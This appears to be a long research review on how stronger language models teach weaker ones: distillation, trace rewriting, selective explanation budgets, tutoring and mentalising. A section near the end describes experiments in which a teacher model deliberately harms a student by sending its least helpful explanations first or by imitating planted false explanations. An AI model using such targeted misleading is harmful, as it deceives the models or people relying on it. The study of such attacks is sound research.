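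The case for the stronger teacher is clearest on the task where the teachers differ most, which asks for the closing brackets that complete a sequence. Given a few worked examples, the 14-billion-parameter teacher solved 32% of these problems and the 72-billion-parameter teacher solved 61%. Over three training runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter student averaged 13% with the weaker teacher and 50% with the stronger one. But the stronger teacher had also supplied more training examples, 90 compared with 49. When Kajitsuka and colleagues used only the 44 problems that both teachers had solved, the student scored 12% with either teacher. On this task, the stronger teacher helped more because it solved more problems, and there was no sign that it explained them better.

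The new results are also weaker evidence about long traces than the short-against-long label suggests, because the puzzles did not require the very long traces that had given small students trouble. The 3-billion-parameter student wrote an average of 448 tokens per puzzle after learning from the long-trace teacher and 244 after learning from the short-trace teacher. On the mathematics tests of Li, Yue and colleagues, the corresponding figures were about 3,385 and 576.

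The two studies answer different questions. When both teachers explain the same problems, small students can learn less from the stronger model's text. When each teacher explains every problem it can solve, a much stronger teacher usually makes up for this disadvantage. Kajitsuka and colleagues advise developers to check first that distillation improves on the untrained student, and then to prefer the stronger teacher if the gap between candidates is large.

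### What long traces leave in a small student

Kim and colleagues examined what training on long traces had changed inside the students. They built teachers by averaging the weights of a reasoning model and a model that answers briefly, in proportions ranging from only the reasoning model to only the brief one. As the brief model's share grows, the teacher at some point almost entirely stops thinking at length. They made three families of these teachers and used each to train three students of about 1 billion parameters or fewer, for nine combinations in total.

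They trained the students with LoRA, whose added weights can change each of a model's weight matrices in only a limited number of directions, 16 in this case. Students whose teachers still thought at length had between five and eight of these directions in common. Students of the briefer teachers mostly lacked them. To find out what the shared directions did, Kim and colleagues removed them from the trained students:

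ΔW′ = (I − VVᵀ) ΔW.

Here ΔW is the change training made to a weight matrix, the columns of V are the shared directions, and I is the identity matrix. The formula subtracts the part of the change that lies along those directions.

Removing the directions cut the use of "wait", "hmm" and similar markers by students of the pure reasoning models from 22 times per 1,000 words to 0.6. Their answers shrank from about 4,800 tokens to 1,100, and their accuracy on a set of MATH problems rose from 13.9% to 24.7%. The same students had scored 26.9% before any training, so the removal mostly repaired damage from distillation. Kim and colleagues also added the directions, at double strength, to students that had learned from brief solutions. The hesitation came back, but the students rarely finished an answer.

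These small students had evidently picked up the style of a reasoning model without its ability. Kim and colleagues used only problems that the teachers that write briefly could also solve, which put long traces at a disadvantage. It is also uncertain how special the shared directions are, because in five of the nine combinations, removing the strongest directions of the training update suppressed the markers about as well as removing the shared ones.

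### Rewriting a trace for its reader

A developer who has only long traces from a strong model can try to make them easier for a weaker model to learn from. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* presents a method for this called CARD. Its premise is that training rewards reasoning models for solving problems, not for writing solutions that a smaller model can follow. CARD targets *failed steps*, the parts of a trace that belong to an approach the teacher later abandoned. A judge model finds the traces that contain failed steps, and a second model with 7 or 8 billion parameters rewrites those traces without changing their final answers.

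The rewriter learns by reinforcement learning. For each problem it produces several versions, and any version that still contains a failed step, or that mentions having edited something, earns nothing. The others compete on two quantities. Write r for the teacher's original reasoning, s for the rewritten version, x for the question and a for the answer. KL(P ‖ Q) measures how far a probability distribution Q is from P and is zero when they are the same. The rewriter earns more for making both of these small:

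KL( rewriter(s | x, r) ‖ student(s | x) )

KL( student(a | x, s) ‖ student(a | x, r) ).

When the first quantity is low, the student, seeing only the question, can predict the rewritten steps about as well as the rewriter can with the original reasoning in front of it. When the second is low, the rewritten reasoning leads the student towards the same answer as the original did. Neither quantity measures whether the student learns from the text, which becomes clear only after fine-tuning.

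The experiments used 30,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, of which the method rewrote 8,819. The table compares students before training, after training on the raw traces, and after training on the set that includes the rewritten traces. "General" is the average score on two tests of science and general knowledge.

| Student | Math: untrained | Raw | Rewritten | General: untrained | Raw | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
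| Llama3.2-1B | 10.4 | 11.4 | 13.8 | 28.5 | 27.5 | 31.0 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 23.6 | 31.5 | 33.9 | 54.6 | 54.5 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 51.8 | 54.2 | 70.0 | 56.3 | 71.1 |

Rewriting added 2.4 to 2.5 points in mathematics for each student, on top of gains over the untrained model. Replacing the flawed traces with other DeepSeek-R1 traces that had no failed steps brought the Qwen student to 52.7%, so the rewriting contributed more than the removal of failed steps.

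The most striking result is the recovery of the Qwen student's general score, which had fallen by almost 14 points after training on raw traces. This is hard to credit to better teaching, because the score was almost as high, at 70.5%, when the same flawed traces were replaced with solutions written by the model the rewriter was trained from. But the student's mathematics score was only 51.5% with those solutions, so the trained rewriter still made a difference there.

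Li, Cao and colleagues found that their student did much worse when they deleted steps, which seems to conflict with removing dead ends. Their deletions left gaps in the reasoning, while CARD's rewriter produces a continuous argument. Their student was also at least four times as large as any of these, and may have been better able to learn from how a teacher recovers from its mistakes.

Only part of the improvement depended on fitting the text to a particular student. Llama3.2-3B scored 31.5% in mathematics with raw traces and 33.9% with a rewriter trained on Llama3.2-3B's own probabilities. It still scored 33.0% with a rewriter trained on Qwen2.5-7B's probabilities, and 32.3% with one trained for Llama3.2-1B.

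## Deciding when to explain on a limited budget

In rationale distillation, the teacher explains every training question, but a teacher that puts its explanations in the student's prompt can choose which questions to explain. Saha and colleagues studied how a teacher should choose when it may explain only some questions.

They prompted both models with four to eight worked examples, each with a human-written explanation. Given a new question, the student normally writes a rationale and then an answer. When the teacher intervenes, its rationale replaces the student's, and the student writes only the answer. The rest of the prompt stays the same.

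The *intervention budget* is the share of test questions on which the teacher may send an explanation. Saha and colleagues tested budgets from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. Each explanation sent counts equally towards the budget, however long it is, and unsent explanations don't count. The teacher may write an explanation for every question and send only a few, so a small budget reduces communication but not the teacher's computation.

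The models were two sizes of Google's Flan-T5, Large (780 million parameters) and XL (3 billion), and LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 65 billion parameters. The questions came from StrategyQA, CommonsenseQA and GSM8K. Rationales for the first two datasets gave relevant facts and left the conclusion to the student. On GSM8K, the teacher sent only the first step, to avoid giving away the answer.

### Explaining questions at random

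The simplest policy is to explain randomly chosen questions. On StrategyQA, Flan-T5-Large scored 58.5% using its own rationales, 60.5% when Flan-T5-XL explained a random fifth of the questions, and 63.0% when it explained all of them. The table shows students' accuracy (%) when rationales for every question come from each of three sources.

| Dataset | Student | Teacher | Student's own | Teacher's | Human |
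|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | Flan-T5-Large | Flan-T5-XL | 58.5 | 63.0 | 82.0 |
| StrategyQA | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-65B | 61.1 | 69.4 | 81.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | Flan-T5-Large | Flan-T5-XL | 84.8 | 89.7 | 95.4 |
| GSM8K | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | 9.6 | 12.3 | 21.1 |
| StrategyQA | Flan-T5-XL | Flan-T5-Large | 68.1 | 61.9 | 87.8 |

Human rationales helped the students far more than any model's did. The students could evidently use good explanations, so they were held back largely by the quality of the teacher's text. But the human rationales came with the datasets and explain the gold label, so they never support a wrong answer. A model teacher's explanations could, since the model might get the question wrong. LLaMA-65B by itself answered only 77.6% of the StrategyQA questions correctly.

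In the last row, the weaker model teaches the stronger one. Flan-T5-XL's accuracy dropped 6 points when it used Flan-T5-Large's rationales, and it fell steadily as the budget grew. When the models used each other's rationales, their accuracies were about a point apart.

### Predicting what an explanation will change

To choose better than at random, the teacher needs a mental model of the student, meaning an estimate of what the student would answer. Saha and colleagues had the teacher build one from a few observed cases. Each case contained a question, the rationales of both models, and the student's answers with and without the teacher's help. The teacher then handled every test question as follows:

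1. Its prompt contained cases of the student answering unaided and an instruction to simulate the student's answer to the new question. The teacher wrote a rationale as the student might, and the probability it then gave to the correct answer served as the student's expected confidence without help, c₀.
2. A second prompt contained cases of the student answering with help. This time the teacher's real rationale for the new question was already in place, and the probability of the correct answer served as the student's expected confidence with help, c₁.
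3. The *expected utility* of explaining the question was the difference, U = c₁ − c₀.
4. The teacher ranked all the questions by U and explained those at the top until the budget ran out.

A made-up example with five yes/no questions shows why the subtraction matters. Suppose the teacher's predictions are accurate and the student answers correctly whenever its confidence in the right answer is above 0.5.

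| Question | c₀ (without help) | c₁ (with help) | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.97 | +0.07 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.85 | +0.50 |
| D | 0.55 | 0.70 | +0.15 |
| E | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.50 |

Without help, the student gets B, D and E right. A budget of 20% allows one explanation. A teacher that picks the lowest confidence without help explains A, but its explanation is too weak to change the answer. A teacher that picks the highest confidence with help explains B, which the student already knew. Either way, the score stays at three out of five. A teacher that picks the largest gain in confidence from help explains C, and the score rises to four. It stays at four as the teacher goes on to explain D, A and B. If the teacher also explains E, the student gets E wrong and the score drops back to three.

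The real results followed the same pattern. The table shows the accuracy (%) of Flan-T5-Large on StrategyQA, with Flan-T5-XL as the teacher.

| Questions ranked by | 20% budget | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 60.4 | 61.1 | 61.0 | 64.3 | 63.0 |
| Teacher's confidence in its own answer | 58.7 | 60.1 | 57.4 | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Low expected confidence without help | 64.2 | 66.7 | 66.8 | 65.4 | 63.0 |
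| High expected confidence with help | 64.8 | 68.3 | 69.7 | 68.3 | 63.0 |
| Expected utility | 67.8 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 69.9 | 63.0 |
| True utility | 76.6 | 80.8 | 81.5 | 78.6 | 63.0 |

When the teacher could explain only 20% of the questions, choosing them by expected utility gave accuracy 7 points higher than choosing them at random. Accuracy peaked at 71.3% with 40% of the questions explained, and explaining the last 20% lowered it from 69.9% to 63.0%. Choosing questions by the teacher's confidence worked no better than choosing at random, because that confidence carries no information about the student.

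For the last row, the student reported its real confidence with and without each explanation. It reached 76.6% at a 20% budget, so the teacher's predictions were useful but far from accurate. However, this method wouldn't save communication, because the student must read every explanation before the teacher can decide which ones to send.

The advantage of subtracting was less consistent elsewhere. On GSM8K, ranking by expected utility gave the best scores, with LLaMA-7B reaching 13.7% at a 20% budget, compared with 12.8% when its teacher, LLaMA-13B, ranked by expected confidence with help alone. On CommonsenseQA, ranking by confidence with help did slightly better at budgets of 60% and 80%. The two methods were also nearly equal when Flan-T5-Large taught the stronger Flan-T5-XL. In that pairing, expected utility made an otherwise harmful teacher helpful, raising the student's score from 68.1%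 to 70.9% at a 20% budget and to 72.6% at 60%.

### How much the gold labels contribute

Explaining 40% of the questions worked better than explaining all of them because many of the explanations did harm. Ranking by true utility brought the student to 81.5%, 23 points above its unaided score, so the teacher's rationales must have corrected its answers on at least 23% of the questions. Yet explaining everything gained only 4.5 points, so the full set of rationales must also have turned right answers into wrong ones on at least 18% of the questions.

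The teacher could avoid much of this harm because it had the gold labels, the correct answers to every test question. It needed them because expected utility is a prediction of the student's confidence in the correct answer. If the teacher's rationale supports a wrong answer, the predicted confidence with help will tend to be low, and the question will rank near the bottom. The rule therefore favours questions where the student needs an explanation and the teacher has a sound one. This helps explain how the student could peak at 71.3% when the teacher alone scored 68.1%.

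Human teachers usually have the answers too, so this is a fair test of how well a teacher that knows the answers can choose when to explain. But in practice, a model that had the gold labels could just give them to the student. Saha and colleagues therefore also tested a version in which the teacher treats its own answers as correct. The table gives the students' accuracy (%) on StrategyQA.

| Student and ranking | 0% budget | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
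|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Large, random order | 58.5 | 60.4 | 61.1 | 61.0 | 64.3 | 63.0 |
| Flan-T5-Large, utility from XL's answers | 58.5 | 62.3 | 62.4 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 63.0 |
| LLaMA-7B, random order | 61.1 | 62.3 | 64.9 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 69.4 |
| LLaMA-7B, utility from 65B's answers | 61.1 | 66.2 | 67.4 | 69.3 | 70.6 | 69.4 |
| LLaMA-7B, utility from gold labels | 61.1 | 66.5 | 70.2 | 71.5 | 72.8 | 69.4 |

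For Flan-T5-Large, the lead over random choice at a 20% budget shrank from 7 points to 2, and explaining only selected examples no longer beat explaining all of them at any budget. The subtraction also added nothing, since ranking by low expected confidence alone gave 62.6%. Sending a fifth of the explanations still produced about 85% of the gain from sending them all.

The LLaMA pair did better. At a 20% budget, LLaMA-7B gained 5 points over no help and 4 over random help. Gold labels would have added almost nothing at that budget, and 2 to 3 points at larger ones. LLaMA-65B is right more often than Flan-T5-XL, so its answers are a better substitute for the gold labels. The score of 70.6% at an 80% budget is slightly higher than the score with full help, but results at that budget varied by almost 4 points between runs.

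A teacher without the gold labels can therefore skip most of its explanations with little harm to the student's performance. The stronger claim, that the student does better with fewer explanations than with all of them, is well supported only when the teacher has the gold labels.

### What later studies of selective help found

These were weak models by current standards. LLaMA-7B solved fewer than 10% of the GSM8K problems unaided. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (Dong, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.2-3B, a later model less than half the size, solved 73%. A more capable teacher might be expected to recognize when not to explain.

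Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Assistants Overassist* that recent language models step in too often when helping a weaker model. They had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2 watch a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student work on 1,500 mathematics problems, debugging tasks and brain teasers. The teacher saw the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time and could step in once. The teachers stepped in 90% of the time, on average after seeing less than a fifth of the reasoning. GPT-5.2 stepped in on 98% of the questions that the student would have got right without help.

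People given the same job on 30 of the brain teasers were more patient than the models. They stepped in 74% of the time, typically about three quarters of the way through, while the models stepped in 94% of the time, about a quarter of the way through. The models were also more likely to give away the whole solution.

In a second condition, Teo and colleagues showed the teachers the student's complete reasoning and told them whether the answer was right. The teachers intervened 54% of the time, and on fewer than 3% of the questions the student had answered correctly. The share of interventions that turned a right answer into a wrong one fell from 5.4% to 1.2%, and the average gain per intervention rose from 20 to 30 points. But because the teachers intervened less often, the gain over all questions fell from 18 points to about 16. Like the ranking based on LLaMA-65B's own answers, this information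 mainly reduced the number of explanations needed.

In *DICE*, Pal, Ji and Srihari (2026) also subtract one outcome from another, this time for mathematics tutoring. Their *intervention value* is the student's expected progress after a tutor's action minus the student's expected progress if the tutor does nothing. They estimate both by running a simulated student several times each way and having another model rate its next step as full, partial or no progress, rather than asking the teacher to predict them. When they applied this measure to existing tutoring data, nearly half of the recommended interventions had no value or did harm. They attribute this to annotators seeing the gold answer, which makes stepping in easy to justify, while the tutor trained on those labels has to decide without it.

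Pal and colleagues then trained a tutor to weight each recommended intervention by its measured value. When students were already correct, earlier tutors had interrupted them 19% to 67% of the time. One version of the new tutor did so 0.2% of the time, and its students solved 79% of the problems, compared with 76% for the best earlier tutor. But it also accepted wrong responses at a rate of 34%, so it did not always recognise when students needed help. A model with 1.5 billion parameters simulated all of these students.

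A teacher might skip the subtraction and help wherever the student seems likely to fail. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can do harm. In the study, a critic model predicted whether an agent, a model that carries out tasks in many steps, was about to fail. If so, the critic either warned the agent or undid its last action. The critic gave a failing run a higher risk score than a successful one about 94% of the time, yet on a question-answering test it cut one agent's success rate by 26 percentage points.

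Their explanation uses two rates. Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails unaided, r the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it ruins. The change in the success rate is

p · r − (1 − p) · d,

which is positive only if p is greater than d / (r + d). In a pilot on household tasks in a simulator, r was 12% and d was 56%, so intervention could help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, and in the full test the best statistically significant gain was 2.8 points. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even perfect prediction of failures would have added no more than 4 to 8 points. A critic that only warns or undoes a step gives the agent much less to work with than a rationale does, so r should be higher for real explanations. The high value of d is harder to dismiss, given how many of Flan-T5-Large's right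 answers its teacher spoiled.

Saha and colleagues charged the same price for every explanation, which they noted was a simplification because longer explanations cost more. Dong and colleagues charge by the token. Their teacher, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, sends only the beginning of its own solution as a hint, and a trained predictor decides whether the student needs the hint and how long it should be. About 80% of GSM8K questions needed no hint. In the more successful version, the student first tries each question two or three times, and the system uses the predictor only if the answers disagree. This version reached 89.1% accuracy and cost 65% less than using the teacher for every question, which would have scored 98.0%. Some of that accuracy comes from the teacher's own answers, because the system hands a question to the teacher when the predictor calls for a long hint.

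Dong and colleagues also gave the same hints to students of three sizes. When the hint was 90% of the teacher's solution, the 1-billion-parameter student gained 33 points and the 8-billion-parameter student gained 10. But the smaller student closed only 60% of its gap to the teacher, while the larger closed 79%. The student with the lowest confidence may therefore benefit least from an explanation, as with question A in the invented example. Hints this long must often contain most of the answer, so these gains partly reflect leakage.

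Other recent systems leave the decision to the student. In *MentorCollab* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the small model writes the solution, and at random points the system checks whether the large model would continue with a different word. If so, both write a short continuation, and either the small model or a small trained network picks one. This raised accuracy by 3 points on average, and about 18% of the final text came from the large model. Checking more often helped on mathematics problems but did not reliably help on graduate-level knowledge questions.

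Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a commercial version, released in April 2026. A cheaper Claude model works on a task and decides when to consult the more capable Opus. Developers can cap the number of consultations, which acts as an intervention budget. With Opus as its advisor, Haiku's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, rose from 19.7% to 41.2%. Sonnet gained 2.7 points on a set of programming tasks and cost 11.9% less per task, but some of the saving may come from the fact that it used extended thinking only when working alone. Anthropic reports no comparison with advice given at random moments, so these results are better evidence that having an advisor helps than that the model judges well when to ask.

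## Tailoring explanations to one student, or misleading it

A teacher that can predict a student's answers might also be able to write explanations that suit that student. Saha and colleagues tested this with a personalisation prompt containing only questions that the student got wrong with its own rationale but right with a human-written one. Each example included the question, the correct answer, the student's failed rationale and the human explanation that fixed the mistake. The teacher then explained new questions, using these examples as a guide. For comparison, they gave an ordinary teacher a random selection of human explanations.

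Flan-T5-XL taught Flan-T5-Large, and LLaMA-65B taught LLaMA-7B. Both teachers used expected utility and the gold labels to choose which StrategyQA questions to explain. The table gives the students' accuracy (%).

| Student and explanations | 20% budget | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Large, ordinary | 67.83 | 71.32 | 71.17 | 69.86 | 62.96 |
| Flan-T5-Large, personalised | 69.28 | 71.61 | 72.63 | 68.55 | 62.73 |
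| Flan-T5-Large, human | 72.34 | 77.72 | 81.51 | 82.09 | 81.36 |
| LLaMA-7B, ordinary | 66.52 | 70.16 | 71.47 | 72.78 | 69.43 |
| LLaMA-7B, personalised | 68.95 | 71.86 | 72.61 | 73.17 | 69.57 |

Personalisation added about 1.5 points for Flan-T5-Large at a 20% budget, which Saha and colleagues round up to 2, and raised its peak accuracy to 72.63%. With the stronger LLaMA teacher, it added 2.4 points at the same budget, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Saha and colleagues accept that the effect may be small. When the teachers explained every question, the advantage disappeared for both students, so the personalised explanations were no better on average. Human explanations helped far more, although their writers had no particular student in mind.

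An earlier version of the paper had a title ending in "Teacher Explanations Improve Students via Theory of Mind". Theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone else knows or believes. The version published at the NeurIPS conference, *Can Language Models Teach?*, has "Personalization" in its subtitle instead of "Theory of Mind".

The personalised prompt produced the explanation that Brooke Shields attended Princeton, and the ordinary prompt produced the one that didn't help. Saha and colleagues noticed that personalised explanations tended to be shorter and more direct. One question was whether the US president during the Spanish-American War died in a similar way to Abraham Lincoln. The student still answered no after reading an ordinary explanation, five sentences long, that McKinley was president and that both he and Lincoln were assassinated. It answered correctly after reading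 only that McKinley was assassinated and was the 25th president.

Direct explanations were not always accurate. For a question about whether Planned Parenthood could tell a university that someone has herpes, the personalised explanation was that the organisation has no access to people's medical records. This is false for its own patients, but it led the student to the correct answer.

Short and direct explanations would probably help any weak student. A human explanation that corrects a student's mistake may also simply be a good explanation. If so, the teacher learned from the prompt to explain well in general rather than to tailor explanations to one student. Giving a student explanations tailored to a different student would distinguish the two possibilities, but Saha and colleagues did not try this.

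### Lessons that carry over

All of these scores are for questions that the student answered with an explanation in its prompt. Saha and colleagues also tested whether LLaMA-65B's explanations helped LLaMA-7B answer other questions. In each of five rounds, the teacher chose two questions by expected utility, explained them using the personalisation prompt, and added them to the student's prompt as worked examples. The student had no human-written examples and got no help with the test questions. The table compares the student's accuracy (%) when the examples had the teacher's explanations, the student's own explanations, or none.

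| Examples in the prompt | Round 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 55.5 | 56.0 | 59.0 | 57.4 | 57.9 |
| With the student's explanations | 56.1 | 55.3 | 54.2 | 53.9 | 53.9 |
| With the teacher's explanations | 55.7 | 60.8 | 60.0 | 59.8 | 61.6 |

The teacher's explanations raised the student's score by about 6 points, to 61.6%, while examples without explanations never raised it above 59%. The student's score fell slightly as it was given more of its own explanations, perhaps because it copied their faults. Most of the gain from the teacher came in the second round, when the prompt held only four examples. Many of these scores varied by 3 to 5 points between runs.

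StrategyQA questions cover unrelated subjects, so a fact about one rarely helps with another. The student more likely learned to recall relevant facts and then draw a conclusion. It learned this equally well from human-written examples, since it had scored 61.1% with them and no teacher. The gain was also smaller than the 8 points LLaMA-7B gained when LLaMA-65B explained every test question.

### Letting the student ask

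A teacher does not have to guess what a student needs if the student can ask. In *INTERACT*, Kendapadi, Zaman and colleagues (2025) had students question a teacher about a source only the teacher could see. They collected 1,347 song lyrics, news articles, film plots, academic papers and images, all from after December 2023 so that the models would not know them. GPT-4o wrote a nine-question quiz on each, and a filter removed questions that GPT-4o-mini could answer without the source. The student asked one question per turn for five turns, and after every turn it took the quiz with the conversation in its prompt.

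Some students first read a lesson, GPT-4o's summary of the document. The table gives quiz accuracy (%) across the four kinds of text for four of the seven models tested. In the last column, the model had the document itself.

| Model | No information | After five questions | Lesson only | Lesson and five questions | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.9 | 73.7 | 78.8 | 81.2 | 90.1 |
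| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38.1 | 60.1 | 70.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 60.3 | 76.8 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 91.2 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 52.8 | 65.2 | 77.8 | 79.6 | 89.8 |

Across all seven models, asking five questions of their own choosing added 12 to 26 points for students that started with nothing, but only 2 to 3 for those that had read the lesson. The lesson was a summary written without any knowledge of the student. Kendapadi and colleagues write that students can match it in as few as five turns, but none of the seven did so on average across the text documents.

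Questions made up for a poor lesson. LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 70.9% on the text quizzes after a lesson from GPT-4o and 65.4% after one from another copy of LLaMA-3.1-8B. After five questions, both averages were about 71.6%.

The teacher's strength also made little difference. Switching between an 8-billion-parameter teacher and a 70-billion-parameter one changed the student's score by at most 1.5 points on any kind of text. But these students had already read a lesson, which left little for any teacher to add. The teacher also mostly had to look things up in a document, which the smaller model could do fairly well.

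To test whether it mattered that students asked their own questions, Kendapadi and colleagues gave each LLaMA model the transcript of the other's conversation. Without a lesson, the 8-billion-parameter student averaged 60.6% with its own transcripts and 61.5% with the larger student's, so it gained just as much from questions it had not asked. The larger student lost only 1.4 points on average when it used the smaller one's transcripts. Kendapadi and colleagues concluded that reading cannot replace active questioning, because the weaker student did not improve significantly with the stronger one's transcript, but these scores suggest that it can. The content of the transcripts clearly mattered, because transcripts about unrelated documents cut GPT-4o-mini's score by 14 to 31 points. But there is no sign that the students' questions were tailored to gaps in their own knowledge.

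### Training text made for one student

More recent studies have mostly tailored training data instead of explanations in a prompt. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* tested its method, CARD, by also training a student on data tailored to a different model, a comparison that Saha and colleagues lacked. Llama3.2-3B scored only 0.9 points lower in mathematics when the rewriter had learned to suit Qwen2.5-7B instead. That difference may be partly chance, since repeated training runs with the Qwen student had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points.

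*Beyond the Answer* provides stronger evidence for starting from the student's own work. The student, Qwen3-8B, drafts several answers to each question from a set of documents. The teacher, Qwen3-14B, edits the best draft and is given the gold label only if that draft's answer is wrong. An untrained copy of the student then reads the draft and the edited versions. Among those that lead it to the correct answer, the method keeps the one that makes that answer most probable.

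The student trained on MuSiQue questions, which require combining several facts. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on new MuSiQue questions and on 2Wiki, a similar dataset the student had not trained on.

| Training text | MuSiQue | 2Wiki |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 34.2 | 51.6 |
| Answers only | 56.2 | 47.9 |
| Student's best draft, unedited | 55.2 | 57.7 |
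| Teacher's explanation, written without the draft | 55.4 | 48.3 |
| Student's draft, edited by the teacher | 58.4 | 68.6 |

With 1,000 test questions per dataset, each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the ranking on MuSiQue is uncertain. On 2Wiki, the student scored 20 points higher when the teacher edited its drafts than when the teacher wrote new explanations, a gap far larger than that margin. Familiar wording may explain part of the gap, because the student trained largely on its own words. The teacher changed only about 1% of the tokens in drafts that were already correct and 30% in those it had to repair. No student in the study trained on another student's edited drafts, which would show how much it mattered that the edits addressed the student's own mistakes.

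Other methods also use the student to judge what suits it. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), the teacher's prompt depends on the type of mistake the student made. The teacher writes several corrections that each keep the usable beginning of the student's attempt, and the method uses the student's probabilities to choose which one to train on. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes testing a correct solution by revealing part of it and measuring how often the student can finish from there. Xu and colleagues instead train the teacher on the student's improvement, so the teacher has to infer from the conversation what each student needs.

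A good match between teacher and student may depend on their model families. In *CoT-X* (2025), eight DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models answered questions using one another's reasoning. Reasoning transferred better within a family than between families. Larger models' reasoning helped many of the models that read it, while the smallest models were sensitive to its quality and format.

None of these studies repeats Saha and colleagues' personalisation prompt with a stronger teacher, so whether that effect has grown is unknown. The closest evidence comes from *Beyond the Answer*, where seven different models took the role of editor. The student's 2Wiki score was 67.0% when another copy of Qwen3-8B edited its drafts, 68.6% with Qwen3-14B, and 64.6% with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time. Gemma models with 12 and 26 billion parameters produced the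 lowest scores, at about 62%. Tailoring has brought larger gains in these newer studies, but the gains seem to come from using the student's own text and probabilities more than from having a stronger teacher. Whether teachers can infer a learner's gaps at all is a separate question, which Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*

### Using the same knowledge to do harm

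A teacher that can predict where its explanations will help can also predict where they will lower the student's accuracy. Saha and colleagues reversed the expected-utility ranking so that Flan-T5-XL explained the lowest-utility questions first, using its usual explanations. The table shows Flan-T5-Large's StrategyQA accuracy (%) under this attack and under a different one that used false explanations.

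| Teacher | 0% budget | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual explanations, highest utility first | 58.5 | 67.8 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 69.9 | 63.0 |
| Usual explanations, lowest utility first | 58.5 | 53.0 | 51.1 | 50.8 | 53.4 | 62.5 |
| False explanations | 58.5 | 67.0 | 69.9 | 68.7 | 66.7 | 62.7 |

With the ranking reversed, the student's accuracy fell to 50.8% at a 60% budget, about what it would get by guessing on yes/no questions. The teacher sent the explanations most likely to spoil a right answer and held back the useful ones, but it wrote nothing deliberately false. Flan-T5-XL's explanations turned right answers into wrong ones on at least 18% of the questions, so a teacher that could identify all of these could have lowered the student's accuracy to about 40%, which is below chance.

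To get false explanations from the teacher, Saha and colleagues first edited human-written ones slightly so that they sounded plausible but supported the wrong answer. In one, strawberries grow high up on a tree, so a person with back pain could pick them without bending. The teacher was given these examples with the matching wrong answers and imitated them on new questions. With the teacher's false explanations, the student scored 1 to 3 points lower than with the usual ones at budgets from 20% to 80%, and almost the same at 100%. It still did better at every budget than it did alone.

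The student answered only 37% of the questions incorrectly when it received all of the false explanations, so the appendix must be wrong to estimate that more than half of them turned its answer wrong. Many of the teacher's explanations must still have been useful despite the false examples. The scores also suggest that this teacher still chose questions where explanations were likely to help, which would have worked against the deception. Saha and colleagues did not combine false explanations with the reversed ranking.

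Both attacks relied on a prompt that didn't mark the teacher's text as coming from another model and made the student answer without first reasoning for itself or checking the facts. Saha and colleagues warn about agents that adopt explanations with "unwarranted trust", and their set-up builds that trust into the prompt. Even without an attack, LLaMA-65B's accuracy fell from 77.6% to 69.1% when it had to answer from the weaker LLaMA-7B's rationales.

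## Whether language model teachers work out what a student knows

LLaMA-7B's teacher could have written its short, direct explanations without knowing anything about its student. Psychologists call reasoning about what someone else knows or wants *mentalising*. A teacher can instead use a *heuristic*, a simple rule such as always pointing out whatever looks most important. The two approaches often lead to the same advice, so good teaching does not prove that a teacher mentalises.

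To test whether a teacher model reasons about what its student knows or follows a heuristic, researchers can set problems on which the two approaches would lead to different advice. They can also change what the teacher knows about the student and check whether its advice changes. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research on language model tutors, treats this change in advice as the real test of whether a tutor models its student.

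### Revealing one connection

Harootonian and colleagues took their problems from the same group's study of human teaching, *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching*. Each problem is a small graph of nodes with different rewards, joined by one-way connections. The student, a simple planning program rather than a language model, starts at the top and moves down to the bottom, collecting the reward at every node it visits. It knows only some of the connections and takes the best path it can find with them. The teacher sees the whole graph, the rewards and the student's path, but not which connections the student knows. The teacher then reveals one connection, and the student can plan a new path.

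The *Bayes-optimal teacher* is a mathematical model of perfect mentalising in this task. It reasons backwards from the path: a student that knew a better path would have taken it, so it must be missing part of every better one. Let K be a set of connections that the student might know, and V(K) the most points it could earn with them. The value of revealing a connection x is

U(x) = sum over all K of P(K | path) · [V(K with x added) − V(K)].

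For each possible state of the student's knowledge, the teacher works out how many more points the student would earn if it learned x. It then averages these gains, weighting each by the probability of that state given the path. Saha and colleagues' expected utility is a similar gain, but their teacher estimated it from a few examples of the student's behaviour.

The *reward heuristic* ignores the student. It adds the rewards at the two ends of each connection and picks the connection with the largest sum. Two other models also use only the graph. One scores a connection by the most points a student could collect from there on, and the other by the average total of all complete paths that include it.

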